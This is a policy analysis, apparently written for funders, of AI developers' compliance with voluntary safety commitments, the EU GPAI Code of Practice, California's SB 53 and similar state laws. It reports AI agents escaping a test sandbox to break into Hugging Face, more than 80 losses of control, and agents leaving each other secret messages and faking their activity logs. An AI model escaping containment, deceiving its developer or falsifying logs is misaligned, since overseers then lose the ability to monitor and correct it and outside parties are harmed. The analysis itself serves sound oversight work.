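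However, a funder who had counted on the pause in 2023 would have been badly wrong. Anthropic says it restructured the policy before its models reached the higher danger levels, where the old commitments would have been hardest to keep. Because it removed the promise rather than breaking it, a study of compliance would record no violation. Zhu counted 86 material changes in the revision, only 28 of which readers could clearly identify from Anthropic's long explanation. The explanation did not mention, for example, that Anthropic had dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

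Anthropic's reasons are also an argument for legislation. A company that fears falling behind its rivals has less reason to drop a safety measure if the law binds them too. Developers' record on voluntary commitments may therefore be a poor guide to how they would treat a burdensome rule that applied to everyone.

### How the GPAI Code of Practice differs

Independent experts drafted the EU's GPAI Code of Practice in consultation with companies and others, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Two of its three chapters, on transparency and copyright, are for every provider of a GPAI model. The third, on safety and security, is for the few that build the most advanced models. A provider that doesn't sign must show by other means that it meets its duties under the AI Act, so leaving the Code doesn't free a developer from those duties, whereas Anthropic could drop its promise.

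The Code also leaves developers less freedom than the Seoul commitments did. Developers still write their own safety frameworks, but they must define measurable levels of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one level that the model has not yet reached. They must explain in a changelog how and why they changed the framework, and send each update to the AI Office within five business days. They must also name the people responsible for managing risk and give them enough staff, money and computing power. This duty is hard to interpret, and the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offers a detailed checklist for part of it.

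#### Who signed

The European Commission's first list of signatories to its code of practice for general-purpose AI had 26 companies on 1 August 2025, Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews. By September 2026, the list in the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had 21, plus xAI, which had signed only one chapter. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were still on it. The list did not include the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba.

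Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which is the part that matters to a funder concerned with catastrophic risks. It must show in some other way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. xAI also accepted a duty to explain changes to its framework, which is encouraging because Zhu found no published explanation for any of its earlier revisions. Zhu found no public explanation for the June 2026 revision either, but xAI may have sent one to the AI Office, since the Code requires companies to give their updates to the Office and not necessarily to the public.

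#### What a company gains by signing

The Commission promises companies that sign the Code less paperwork and more legal certainty. *AI Act*, a note by the French law firm UGGC Avocats, calls this a presumption of compliance, which goes further than the Commission's own description of the Code as an "adequate voluntary tool" for showing compliance. The note also reports that the Commission has announced stricter checks on companies that don't sign. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) adds that signers can expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

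Signers also get a say in how the Commission interprets the Code, through a taskforce that the AI Office chairs. At the July 2026 meeting, the Office addressed "marginal risk" clauses, which let a developer relax its safeguards because a competitor's model already poses a similar danger. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had both added such clauses to their frameworks in 2025. The Office said that companies may use them only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence, according to *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, a German report on the meeting. Under the White House and Seoul commitments, nobody could close such a loophole after companies had signed.

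Lighter scrutiny could cause problems if the Office treats a signature as evidence of good conduct. For example, if it checked non-signers three times as often as signers, a company that planned to do the minimum would have a good reason to sign. The arrangement works well only if the Office also looks closely at what signers do, and the previous section showed that it has few people for this.

#### Do signers follow the Code?

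The number of signers is weak evidence of how many follow the Code. Two days before the AI Office's enforcement powers began, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reported OpenAI's description of how its safety, security and transparency work matches the Code. The description helps outsiders see what OpenAI thinks it has to do, but it is a self-assessment. The Office's late-August information requests concern the AI Act's duties in general, and the Office has not published a list of recipients that would allow a comparison between signers and non-signers.

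Zhu offers an indirect test of whether the Code and California's SB 53 have made changes easier to follow. Of the eight revisions that came with an explanation, five dated from 2026, when both applied. Under the strict measure, 67% of the changes in those five were silent, compared with 60% in the three earlier revisions. With so few revisions the increase means little, but there is no sign of improvement. Both sets of rules allow companies to explain a revision in general terms, without listing every commitment they have changed. Anthropic now keeps a separate document, with a changelog, to show compliance with these laws. However, it had withdrawn the document's three earlier versions when Zhu looked for them, so readers could not check the changelog against the text.

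### What compliance rates does this record support?

Most companies in these studies are not the main targets of frontier AI laws, so the table also gives separate figures for seven large American developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI.

| Instrument | What the figure counts | All companies | Seven large developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | Points for publicly documented action | 53% | 74% (xAI did not sign) |
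| White House commitments | The same, for red-teaming only | 35% | 67% (xAI did not sign) |
| Seoul commitments | Signers that published a framework | 60% | 100% |
| Seoul commitments | Signers whose framework had conditions for halting development, December 2025 | 40% | 71% |
| Safety frameworks | Commitments at least as strong after a revision | 57% | 58% (no Amazon revision) |
| GPAI Code | Signed the safety and security chapter | No meaningful total | 86% |

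If a rule clearly requires a document, a funder can assume that nearly all large developers will publish it. This is consistent with the 80% to 90% that drug companies' record suggested. For smaller and less well-known companies, 60% is a better starting point.

The red-teaming figure is the closest of these to a measure of substantive compliance, and it is only 67% even for large developers. It could be too low, because companies may test more than they disclose, or too high, because nobody checked the tests. The funder should also allow for later revisions. If a weakened commitment keeps half its value (an invented figure), one major revision leaves about 79% of the original value (58% plus half of 42%). A promise to test models would then be worth about 53% of its full value after one revision (0.67 × 0.79), before the funder subtracts what companies would have done anyway. The funder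 can't yet make a similar estimate for the GPAI Code, because signing it is not the same as complying with it.

Even an accurate compliance rate can mislead when companies write their own rules. If one developer makes ten demanding commitments and keeps seven, while another makes two easy ones and keeps both, the second has the higher compliance rate even though the first has done much more. If the first then deletes the three commitments it failed to keep, its rate rises from 70% to 100% without any change in how it treats its models.

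xAI's framework contained a real example of an easy rule. Until June 2026 its threshold for releasing a system was a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a test of whether models lie. A model that answered dishonestly 49% of the time would have complied. xAI has since replaced the number with a general statement that it will judge whether each risk is acceptable, which is even harder to fail.

SB 53 legally requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to keep their promises but also a reason to promise less. Under the GPAI Code, the AI Office can challenge thresholds that a developer sets too low. A funder should therefore expect a self-written framework to achieve more where a regulator reviews its contents than where the regulator only checks that the company followed it.

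## What has California's frontier AI law been able to enforce?

In SB 53's first eleven months, a watchdog group twice accused OpenAI of breaking the law, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has sued OpenAI over the break-in under older, general laws, but he has not announced any penalty under SB 53. A funder who helped pass SB 53 has to estimate how much of this activity to credit to the law.

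### What developers must disclose, and to whom

Some documents that SB 53 requires are public, and others go only to the state. The table is based on the final text in the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025).

| Document | Who must produce it | Deadline | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | Review every year; publish important changes, with reasons, within 30 days | Public |
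| Report on a new model | All frontier developers; large ones must add summaries of their risk assessments | On or before release | Public |
| Summary of risks from models used inside the company | Large developers | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses | Office of Emergency Services |
| Report of a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services |

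If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Developers may remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must describe what they removed and why.

According to Monitor Daily's *Who's Monitoring the Monster?*, a large developer can face a $1 million penalty if it fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report an incident, or breaks its own framework. A summary by the law firm O'Melveny also describes the penalty as applying to large developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must report incidents too, but it therefore doesn't face the same penalty for failing to do so.

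The state also has no routine way to find out whether a developer is following its framework. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from an advocacy group, says that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. SB 53 makes whistleblowing safer by barring developers from punishing or silencing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, and by requiring large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel. But California lacks the AI Office's power to test models.

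### GPT-5.3-Codex and an "ambiguous" promise

OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that it was the first model OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its safety framework. The framework required special safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI released the model without these safeguards.

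OpenAI said it had complied with SB 53 and that the group had misread the framework, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". In the model's safety report, OpenAI wrote that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. Its tests and internal safety advisers had found that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. But OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on indirect tests. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led the rankings for completing tasks alone. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

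If the case reached a court, good faith might not be enough to clear OpenAI. SB 53 excuses a false statement about a framework if the developer made it reasonably and in good faith, but the section that requires developers to comply with their frameworks contains no such exception. The court would also have to decide what the framework meant, and a developer that writes vague promises has a better chance of winning that argument.

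OpenAI could also have avoided the dispute by changing its framework. SB 53 lets a developer weaken its rules as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A successful case over GPT-5.3-Codex might therefore have made OpenAI word its framework more carefully without adding any safeguards to the model. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged breach embarrassing because the law requires so little.

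The financial threat was weak too. Suppose OpenAI had seen a 20% chance that the Attorney General would sue and a 50% chance that he would then win the maximum for one violation:

Expected penalty: 0.2 × 0.5 × $1 million = $100,000
One day's delay to a model that earns $5 billion a year: $13.7 million

These figures are invented, but the expected penalty would have to be more than a hundred times larger to justify waiting even a day.

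Bonta's office told Nolan that it would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. It has not announced any action over the model since. The office's list of its recent AI work in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Attorney General's Office, October 2026) includes investigations, legal advice to businesses and letters to AI companies, but no case under SB 53.

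In September the Midas Project made a second allegation, this time about OpenAI's Astra models. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports the group's claim that OpenAI had promised to publish risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so. This allegation should be easier to settle than the first, because an official can check whether a document is missing without having to interpret an ambiguous sentence. If the state does not act on such a complaint when it is well-founded, a funder should lower their estimates of both formal and substantive compliance.

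### Why California did not require a report on the break-in

State officials discussed the Hugging Face break-in at a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

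| What counts as a critical safety incident | How the break-in compares |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights, and a person dies or suffers injury | No reported injury |
| A catastrophic risk causes harm, meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or over $1 billion in property damage from one incident | An unsupervised cyberattack is the right type of event, but the harm was nowhere near this scale |
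| A developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or suffers injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The requirement for death, injury or enormous damage clearly rules out the first three kinds. Deception is the only kind that requires no such harm, but it has an exception for tests designed to produce deception. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skill, so a model that tricked its developer during the test would not obviously fall under the exception. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* overstates the exception by saying that the law excludes the sort of evaluation OpenAI was running.

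There is some evidence that the agents did deceive OpenAI. In late August, after Snow had spoken, the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. The state could still reasonably conclude that the deception did not materially raise the risk of a catastrophe, a phrase the law does not define. The emergency office has not publicly changed its position. A spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

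The threshold limits only the duty to report incidents. OpenAI still had to follow its framework, and SB 53 requires frameworks to cover risks from models used internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. If OpenAI ran the tests in a way that broke its framework, the state could seek a penalty even though nobody was hurt. OpenAI also had to send the state regular summaries of its assessments of risks from internal use. Only officials who need to know can read them, so outsiders cannot tell whether they contained any warning. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

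The narrow threshold also leaves the state with an incomplete record of near misses. OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* stresses that these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and some may have been trivial. But if none of them hurt anyone or involved the kind of deception the law covers, OpenAI could lawfully have reported none of them to the emergency office.

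Several people involved in the law now want it changed. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which the company had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the stricter bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, believes the vetoed bill would have covered the break-in. That bill would also have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. Wiener was running for Congress when he said this and had an interest in being proved right, but the audits would at least have given somebody outside OpenAI a reason to look. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats change.

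The drawback of a wider definition is that the emergency office would have more reports to sort. If five developers each had 80 losses of control a year and had to report them all, the office would receive 400 reports a year and need staff who could tell a harmless configuration error from an early sign of something serious. A compromise would be to require a report whenever an agent gets into someone else's system, even if nobody is hurt.

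### The cases brought under older laws

On 3 August 2026, weeks after the break-in, attorneys general from 15 states wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in a letter published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026). They said OpenAI might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws. They asked it to preserve 11 types of evidence, protect whistleblowers, and stop testing its models on advanced hacking until it could show that it could do so safely. None of the 15 states has a frontier AI law like California's, and California did not sign.

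The letter does not force OpenAI to stop the tests. Forcing it to stop could do some harm, because developers learn from such tests how dangerous a model is before they release it. SB 53 also requires developers to explain how they assess dangerous capabilities. A better-isolated test would serve both aims, but a developer that stopped testing to avoid a lawsuit would know less about its own models.

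Bonta took longer but has gone further. *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (Hu and Dastin, 2026) reports that in February 2026 his office was building an AI oversight unit and told OpenAI that it had an "ongoing interest" in the safety of its products. That interest came partly from a binding agreement OpenAI signed in 2025, when Bonta cleared its corporate restructuring. Among other things, the agreement required an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. Politico reported on the agreement when Bonta opened his investigation, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Bonta said he was also watching whether the wider industry complied with existing laws on consumer protection, competition, data security, privacy and civil rights.

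The California Attorney General's office served a subpoena on OpenAI around the start of October and sued on 16 November. The title page of its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The state says that OpenAI misled people by claiming to test its models in secure, constantly monitored environments, while it missed or ignored signs that agents had already got out. The state also claims that unsafe testing is a public nuisance because it endangers a large part of the public. Neither law requires the state to show that anyone was injured.

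OpenAI's spokesperson said the lawsuit seemed to single out the company over a problem that every major lab had found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The company also said it had investigated the incidents openly and would keep working with Bonta's office. The complaint, by contrast, alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. No court has ruled on these claims.

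The fines in the case could be smaller than those under SB 53. The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of the 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities, the total would be:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

That is less than half the maximum for a single breach of SB 53. If the court counted every misled customer separately, 100,000 customers would bring the total to $500 million. But the fines may matter less than the other remedies the state wants. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta is asking a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI could pay a $1 million penalty and carry on as before, whereas an order to isolate test environments properly would change its behaviour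 directly.

Private groups can use the Unfair Competition Law too. In November 2026 Public Citizen and three other advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies under it (Platkin LLP, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). Only the Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53, so a developer would have little to fear from that law if the Attorney General were friendly or overstretched. Private lawsuits make the threat of enforcement less dependent on one official.

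Bonta's decision to sue is also evidence of political will. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that California has attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the boom has helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Anyone estimating enforcement would have been wrong to assume that California would never risk upsetting these companies.

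Still, a funder cannot credit the lawsuit to SB 53 just because both concern OpenAI's safety practices. The Unfair Competition Law would have existed anyway. SB 53 may have helped indirectly, because it makes developers publish detailed safety statements that the state can later compare with their conduct. If, for example, a court order would reduce risk by 20 points, and documents published under SB 53 raised the state's chance of winning one from 40% to 50%, the funder could credit the law with 2 points (10% of 20). Without SB 53, the case would still have had an expected risk reduction of 8 points.

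General laws also have weaknesses. A developer learns what these laws require only after something has gone wrong and a court has ruled, which may take years. Legal claims over misleading statements can lead a developer to promise less, although SB 53 stops large developers from saying nothing.

### What California has not yet settled

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, says SB 53 trusts companies to design their own safety practices and relies on government to check their claims. The report describes the law as a first step that should produce evidence for later policy. By that standard, SB 53 could be useful even if it changed little in its first year, provided the state learns enough to write better rules.

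The report identifies several choices that will affect how well this works, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how officials should sort through information about incidents. The dispute between OpenAI and the Midas Project over GPT-5.3-Codex shows why the level of detail matters. They would have had less to argue about if the state had required precise conditions for each safeguard.

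Ziosi says California also needs more people and organisations that can assess models, and must make sure it learns of serious incidents. The state has started on the reporting system. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes a confidential channel through which developers can send incident reports and summaries of internal risks. Someone who helped write the Carnegie report has since joined Cal OES, which suggests that the office is hiring people who know the subject. The complaint against OpenAI names eight lawyers besides Bonta, which is a reasonable team for one lawsuit, but they cannot do the work of engineers who know how to test a model.

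Outsiders will get their first official information in 2027, when the emergency office must begin reporting on the incidents it receives, according to LAist. The office must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. A report with no incidents would give a funder little reason to raise an estimate of compliance, because it could mean that nothing serious happened, that serious events fell below the reporting threshold, or that companies did not report what they should have.

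### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have passed laws with the same basic parts as SB 53, as AEI notes, but they differ in how they support enforcement. When New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, the announced maximum penalty was $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, with the Attorney General bringing the cases. New York also planned a new office for frontier AI inside its Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. For a developer that broke the law twenty times, the difference would be considerable:

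California: 20 × $1 million = $20 million
New York: $1 million + (19 × $3 million) = $58 million

Both sums are still tiny compared with the EU's maximum of $1.5 billion for the hypothetical developer. New York's specialist office may matter more than its higher penalties, because its staff will have the job of reading what developers submit. A department that has supervised banks also knows how to question a company with more experts than it has.

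Illinois addresses verification more directly, through annual outside audits. An auditor can compare a framework with what engineers actually did, which neither the Midas Project nor a journalist can do from public documents. The auditors will depend on developers for access and perhaps for their fees, but even a cautious audit report would give the state a better starting point than a rumour. If a developer improves its testing throughout the company to satisfy Illinois, California and New York will benefit too, and a funder who credited the improvement separately to each state's law would count it three times.

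### Will SB 53 survive?

A federal law could override all three state laws, and the Trump administration has tried to limit what states can do. Bonta says he has opposed three federal attempts to stop states from regulating AI. One was an inquiry by the Federal Communications Commission, which he called a "dangerous overreach" in his office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*. President Trump also signed an executive order in 2025 to block state laws on AI safety, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and SB 53 is still in force.

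CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed voluntary safety principles at the end of September 2026. The administration could argue that the principles make state laws unnecessary. In the same month, a group of attorneys general from both parties, including Bonta, urged Congress to regulate the largest AI models. If Congress does so, it may well override state laws as part of the compromise.

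Court rulings could also weaken SB 53. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is challenging a different California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, arguing that it violates the company's right to free speech. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a broad ruling on appeal could undermine other disclosure laws. Such a ruling would put SB 53's public frameworks at risk. Its confidential incident reports might be easier to defend, since developers send them only to the state.

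Three failed attempts are not much evidence, but they allow a rough estimate. One standard method adds an imaginary success and an imaginary failure to the record, which gives the next attempt a one-in-five chance (1 ÷ 5). If there is one serious attempt a year, and a further 5% chance each year that a court strikes the law down, the chance that SB 53 survives is:

One year: 0.8 × 0.95 = 76%
Three years: 0.76 × 0.76 × 0.76 = 44%

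The method is probably too pessimistic, because Congress finds it hard to pass any major law and many states, both Republican and Democratic, want to keep their powers. If each federal attempt has a 10% chance of success, the chance of survival rises to about 86% for one year and 63% for three. A reasonable starting range is therefore 75% to 85% for the next year and 45% to 65% for the next three.

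The funder should discount each year's value by the chance that the law is still in force that year. Multiplying the full three-year value by the chance that the law survives to the end would leave out the value it provides if it lasts only two years. If any loss comes at the start of a year, SB 53's expected value is between 59% and 74% of its full three-year value, before any discount for weak enforcement.

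The loss would be smaller if a federal law imposed the same duties. California's emergency office can already recognise federal incident-reporting rules that are at least as strict as the state's, according to Counsel Stack. But if Congress copied SB 53 and barred states from going further, the gap that kept the break-in out of the state's reports would apply nationwide, and California could no longer fix it.

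## Would developers have done the same without the law?

Even if SB 53 survives and every developer obeys it, a funder can credit it only with what developers would not have done anyway. A compliance rate doesn't measure this, because it mixes two questions: whether developers do what a rule says, and whether the rule is the reason. Compare two invented rules:

| | Rule that copies existing practice | Rule aimed at laggards |
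|---|---|---|
| Developers that comply in substance | 95% | 40% |
| Developers that would have done the same anyway (the baseline) | 93% | 5% |
| Additional behaviour change | 2 points | 35 points |

The second rule changes the behaviour of more than 17 times as many developers as the first, even though most developers ignore it. But the table counts all developers equally. If the laggards train weak models, changing their behaviour may prevent little harm, so a funder should give more weight to developers whose models carry more risk.

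Nobody can observe what developers would have done without the law, so a funder has to infer it from what they did before the law, what they have said about the law, and how similar companies behave where it does not apply.

### How much was already normal practice

SB 53 mostly made existing practices compulsory. Legislators acknowledged in its findings that the major developers already published safety frameworks. Anthropic published its first framework two years before the governor signed the law. Under the text in AGORA, a developer can meet the duty to report on a new model by putting the required information in a system card, the technical report that large developers were already publishing with new models.

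The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for legislators, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), called the bill "very light-touch" and noted that it sets no standards for what developers disclose. They only have to explain "whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risks. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said in Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025) that the companies concerned were "basically already doing these things". Anthropic, which supported the bill, said that much of its compliance framework evolved from practices it had followed for years.

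Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* says more carefully that the law codifies practices that major companies "already claim to follow". A company can claim to test its models thoroughly without doing so. Nearly all large developers would therefore publish a framework without the law, but fewer would follow one, and nobody knows how many fewer. So SB 53 could change behaviour more by requiring developers to follow their frameworks than by requiring them to publish them.

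Before passing SB 53, legislators also excluded some of the companies with the most room to improve by raising the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. In December 2025, METR still listed six signers of the Seoul commitments without a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. SB 53's computing and revenue thresholds probably exclude most or all of them. The EU's duties have no minimum revenue, so they can cover more of the companies that lag behind.

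California's reports on internal use are the clearest case of a new duty. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out that developers have no standard way to report on their internal use of models, and that neither SB 53 nor the GPAI Code specifies what to tell regulators. There was some voluntary scrutiny. For example, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found new weaknesses. But if seven large developers each send California a summary every three months, its officials will receive 28 a year that they would probably not have seen otherwise. The summaries will reduce risk only if officials act on them or if writing them makes developers more careful.

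The baseline can also include some effects of regulation. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes government rules and company practices as having evolved together. Some developers may have written frameworks in 2024 and 2025 because they expected laws or hoped to influence them. A funder who paid for the final campaign for SB 53 should still treat those frameworks as part of the baseline, but one who has supported AI regulation in general since 2022 could reasonably claim some credit for them.

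### Signs that the laws added something

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, 13 days before SB 53 took effect, and was the first major AI company to set out its plans for complying, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). OpenAI (2026) announced a similar document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May 2026. Its stated purpose is to meet the "baseline legal requirements" of laws including SB 53, and it also serves as a public summary of the framework OpenAI must have under the GPAI Code. Neither document would exist in this form without the laws. But both companies already had a voluntary policy on many of the same risks, and both have kept it, so only what is new in the compliance documents should be attributed to the laws.

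One new part of developers' documents may be their coverage of harmful manipulation, such as using a model to interfere in an election. The GPAI Code calls for developers to assess this risk, while SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not mention it. Anthropic added preliminary risk levels for manipulation to its compliance framework in March 2026, according to Zhu. OpenAI's document so far has only a short paragraph on manipulation, under its own heading, and sets no risk levels for it. The paragraph describes the company's approach as "exploratory" and suggests that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. The Code probably explains why both documents cover manipulation, although developers might have covered it anyway as models became more persuasive.

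xAI's timing is even more suggestive. It published a new version of its framework on 30 December 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect, and changed the title from "Risk Management Framework" to "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework", which is almost exactly the statute's term. SB 53 very likely explains the date and the title. The content changed much less. Of the 43 commitments Zhu traced from the previous version, xAI strengthened three and weakened one, and it added five new ones. xAI had also revised the framework that August, so it might have made some of these changes without the law.

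Zhu's data also allow a rough comparison across companies, between six revisions from before 2026 and six from 2026. Developers added 52 commitments in the earlier six and 121 in the later six, including 57 from Meta. Without Meta, the average still rises from about 9 new commitments per revision to about 13. The laws could have caused this increase, but models also gained new abilities over the same period, which gave developers more to write about. The comparison also exaggerates the increase, because the only public English version of Naver's old framework was a summary, so some of the "new" commitments may be old. The share of changes to existing commitments that weakened them fell from 78% to 72%, a drop small enough to be chance.

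A company's first framework would be stronger evidence of the law's effect. None seems to have appeared publicly, since Zhu's collection in September 2026 covered the same twelve developers that METR had counted in December 2025. However, under the GPAI Code, developers send their full frameworks to the AI Office and may publish only a summary. Mistral, which signed the Code, could have written its first framework for the Office without outsiders knowing. If it did, the Code would be much of the reason.

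The AI Act has left few visible signs among smaller developers. In *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) searched more than 4.2 million description pages for models, datasets and applications on Hugging Face and found 1,394 that mentioned the Act, or about one in 3,000. About 81% of these mentions were claims about compliance or who was responsible for it, often in a sentence or two that did not explain how the developer complied. Some developers passed the responsibility to their users.

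The study can't show how many developers obey the Act. A developer can comply without naming the law, many of the projects fall outside the GPAI duties, and free open-source models are exempt from some of them. The researchers also collected their data within two months of the Commission gaining the power to fine.

They did find one product decision with a stated link to the Act. The owner of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, two image generators from 2022, withdrew its support for them partly to "get ahead of" the Act's requirements. It also said it wanted to tidy up its range, and companies normally retire models that old eventually. The Act may have brought the decision forward by a year or two, which would be a real but small effect.

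Delayed releases in the EU are hard to interpret. When Apple held back its Apple Intelligence features from EU users in 2024, it blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. Companies may also delay because of privacy law, translation or a shortage of computing power. Even a delay caused by the AI Act doesn't necessarily make anyone safer. A developer might release a model in the United States in March and the same model in the EU in May, once its lawyers have finished the documents.

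### What a law can do without fines

A law that changes almost nothing in its first year can still prevent developers from becoming less careful later. Suppose that 95% of developers follow a practice for three years under a law, and that without it the share would have fallen from 93% in the first year to 80% in the second and 65% in the third:

Additional behaviour change: 2, 15 and 30 points, or about 16 points a year on average

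An evaluator who stopped after the first year would have found only the 2 points. Anthropic made this argument for SB 53, saying the law prevents developers from quietly abandoning their commitments as models become more capable or competition increases.

SB 53 gives only partial protection, since developers can still weaken their frameworks openly. Anthropic and OpenAI have also each split their promises between a compliance document and a voluntary policy, and the legal duty to follow a framework probably covers only the compliance document. Eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic openly dropped the promise to pause that was in its voluntary policy, and the law did not stop it.

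SB 53's ban on false and misleading statements is wider, covering anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk, including in a voluntary policy, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A developer would therefore take a legal risk by leaving a promise on its website after deciding not to keep it.

A law also gives employees and outsiders something specific to cite. Under SB 53, certain safety staff can report a breach of the law itself, even if nobody has been hurt. Without the duty to follow a framework, the Midas Project could have accused OpenAI of breaking a promise, but not of breaking the law. Legislators removed contractors from the whistleblower protection, which leaves a gap because developers often hire outside testers.

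Legislators can also strengthen a weak law later. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of the models and developers that SB 53 covers, which could bring in some of the companies it now misses. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, SB 53 has already inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. If SB 53 made the Illinois law and its outside audits more likely, SB 53's supporters deserve some of the credit for those audits. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it also said that developers should have to give more detail about their tests.

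### How a weak law can do harm

Staff who write compliance documents may have less time for safety work. Anthropic's compliance framework went through four versions in about seven months, and two of the updates were partly meant to keep it consistent with the company's voluntary policy. Safety work suffers little if lawyers write these documents, but it suffers more if the engineers who run the tests also have to write about them twice. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published figures on this.

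Developers may also replace specific promises with the general language of a statute. Anthropic's voluntary policy used to describe plans for independent checks of its security, including tests by expert attackers with a strong record in competitions. Zhu found that the compliance framework says only that security controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed". California can probably enforce the new sentence, but the old promise required more. The exchange was worthwhile only if Anthropic would not have kept that promise voluntarily. When xAI dropped its numerical limit on dishonest answers in June 2026, the vaguer replacement used the AI Act's term "systemic risk", which suggests that xAI had the EU rules in mind.

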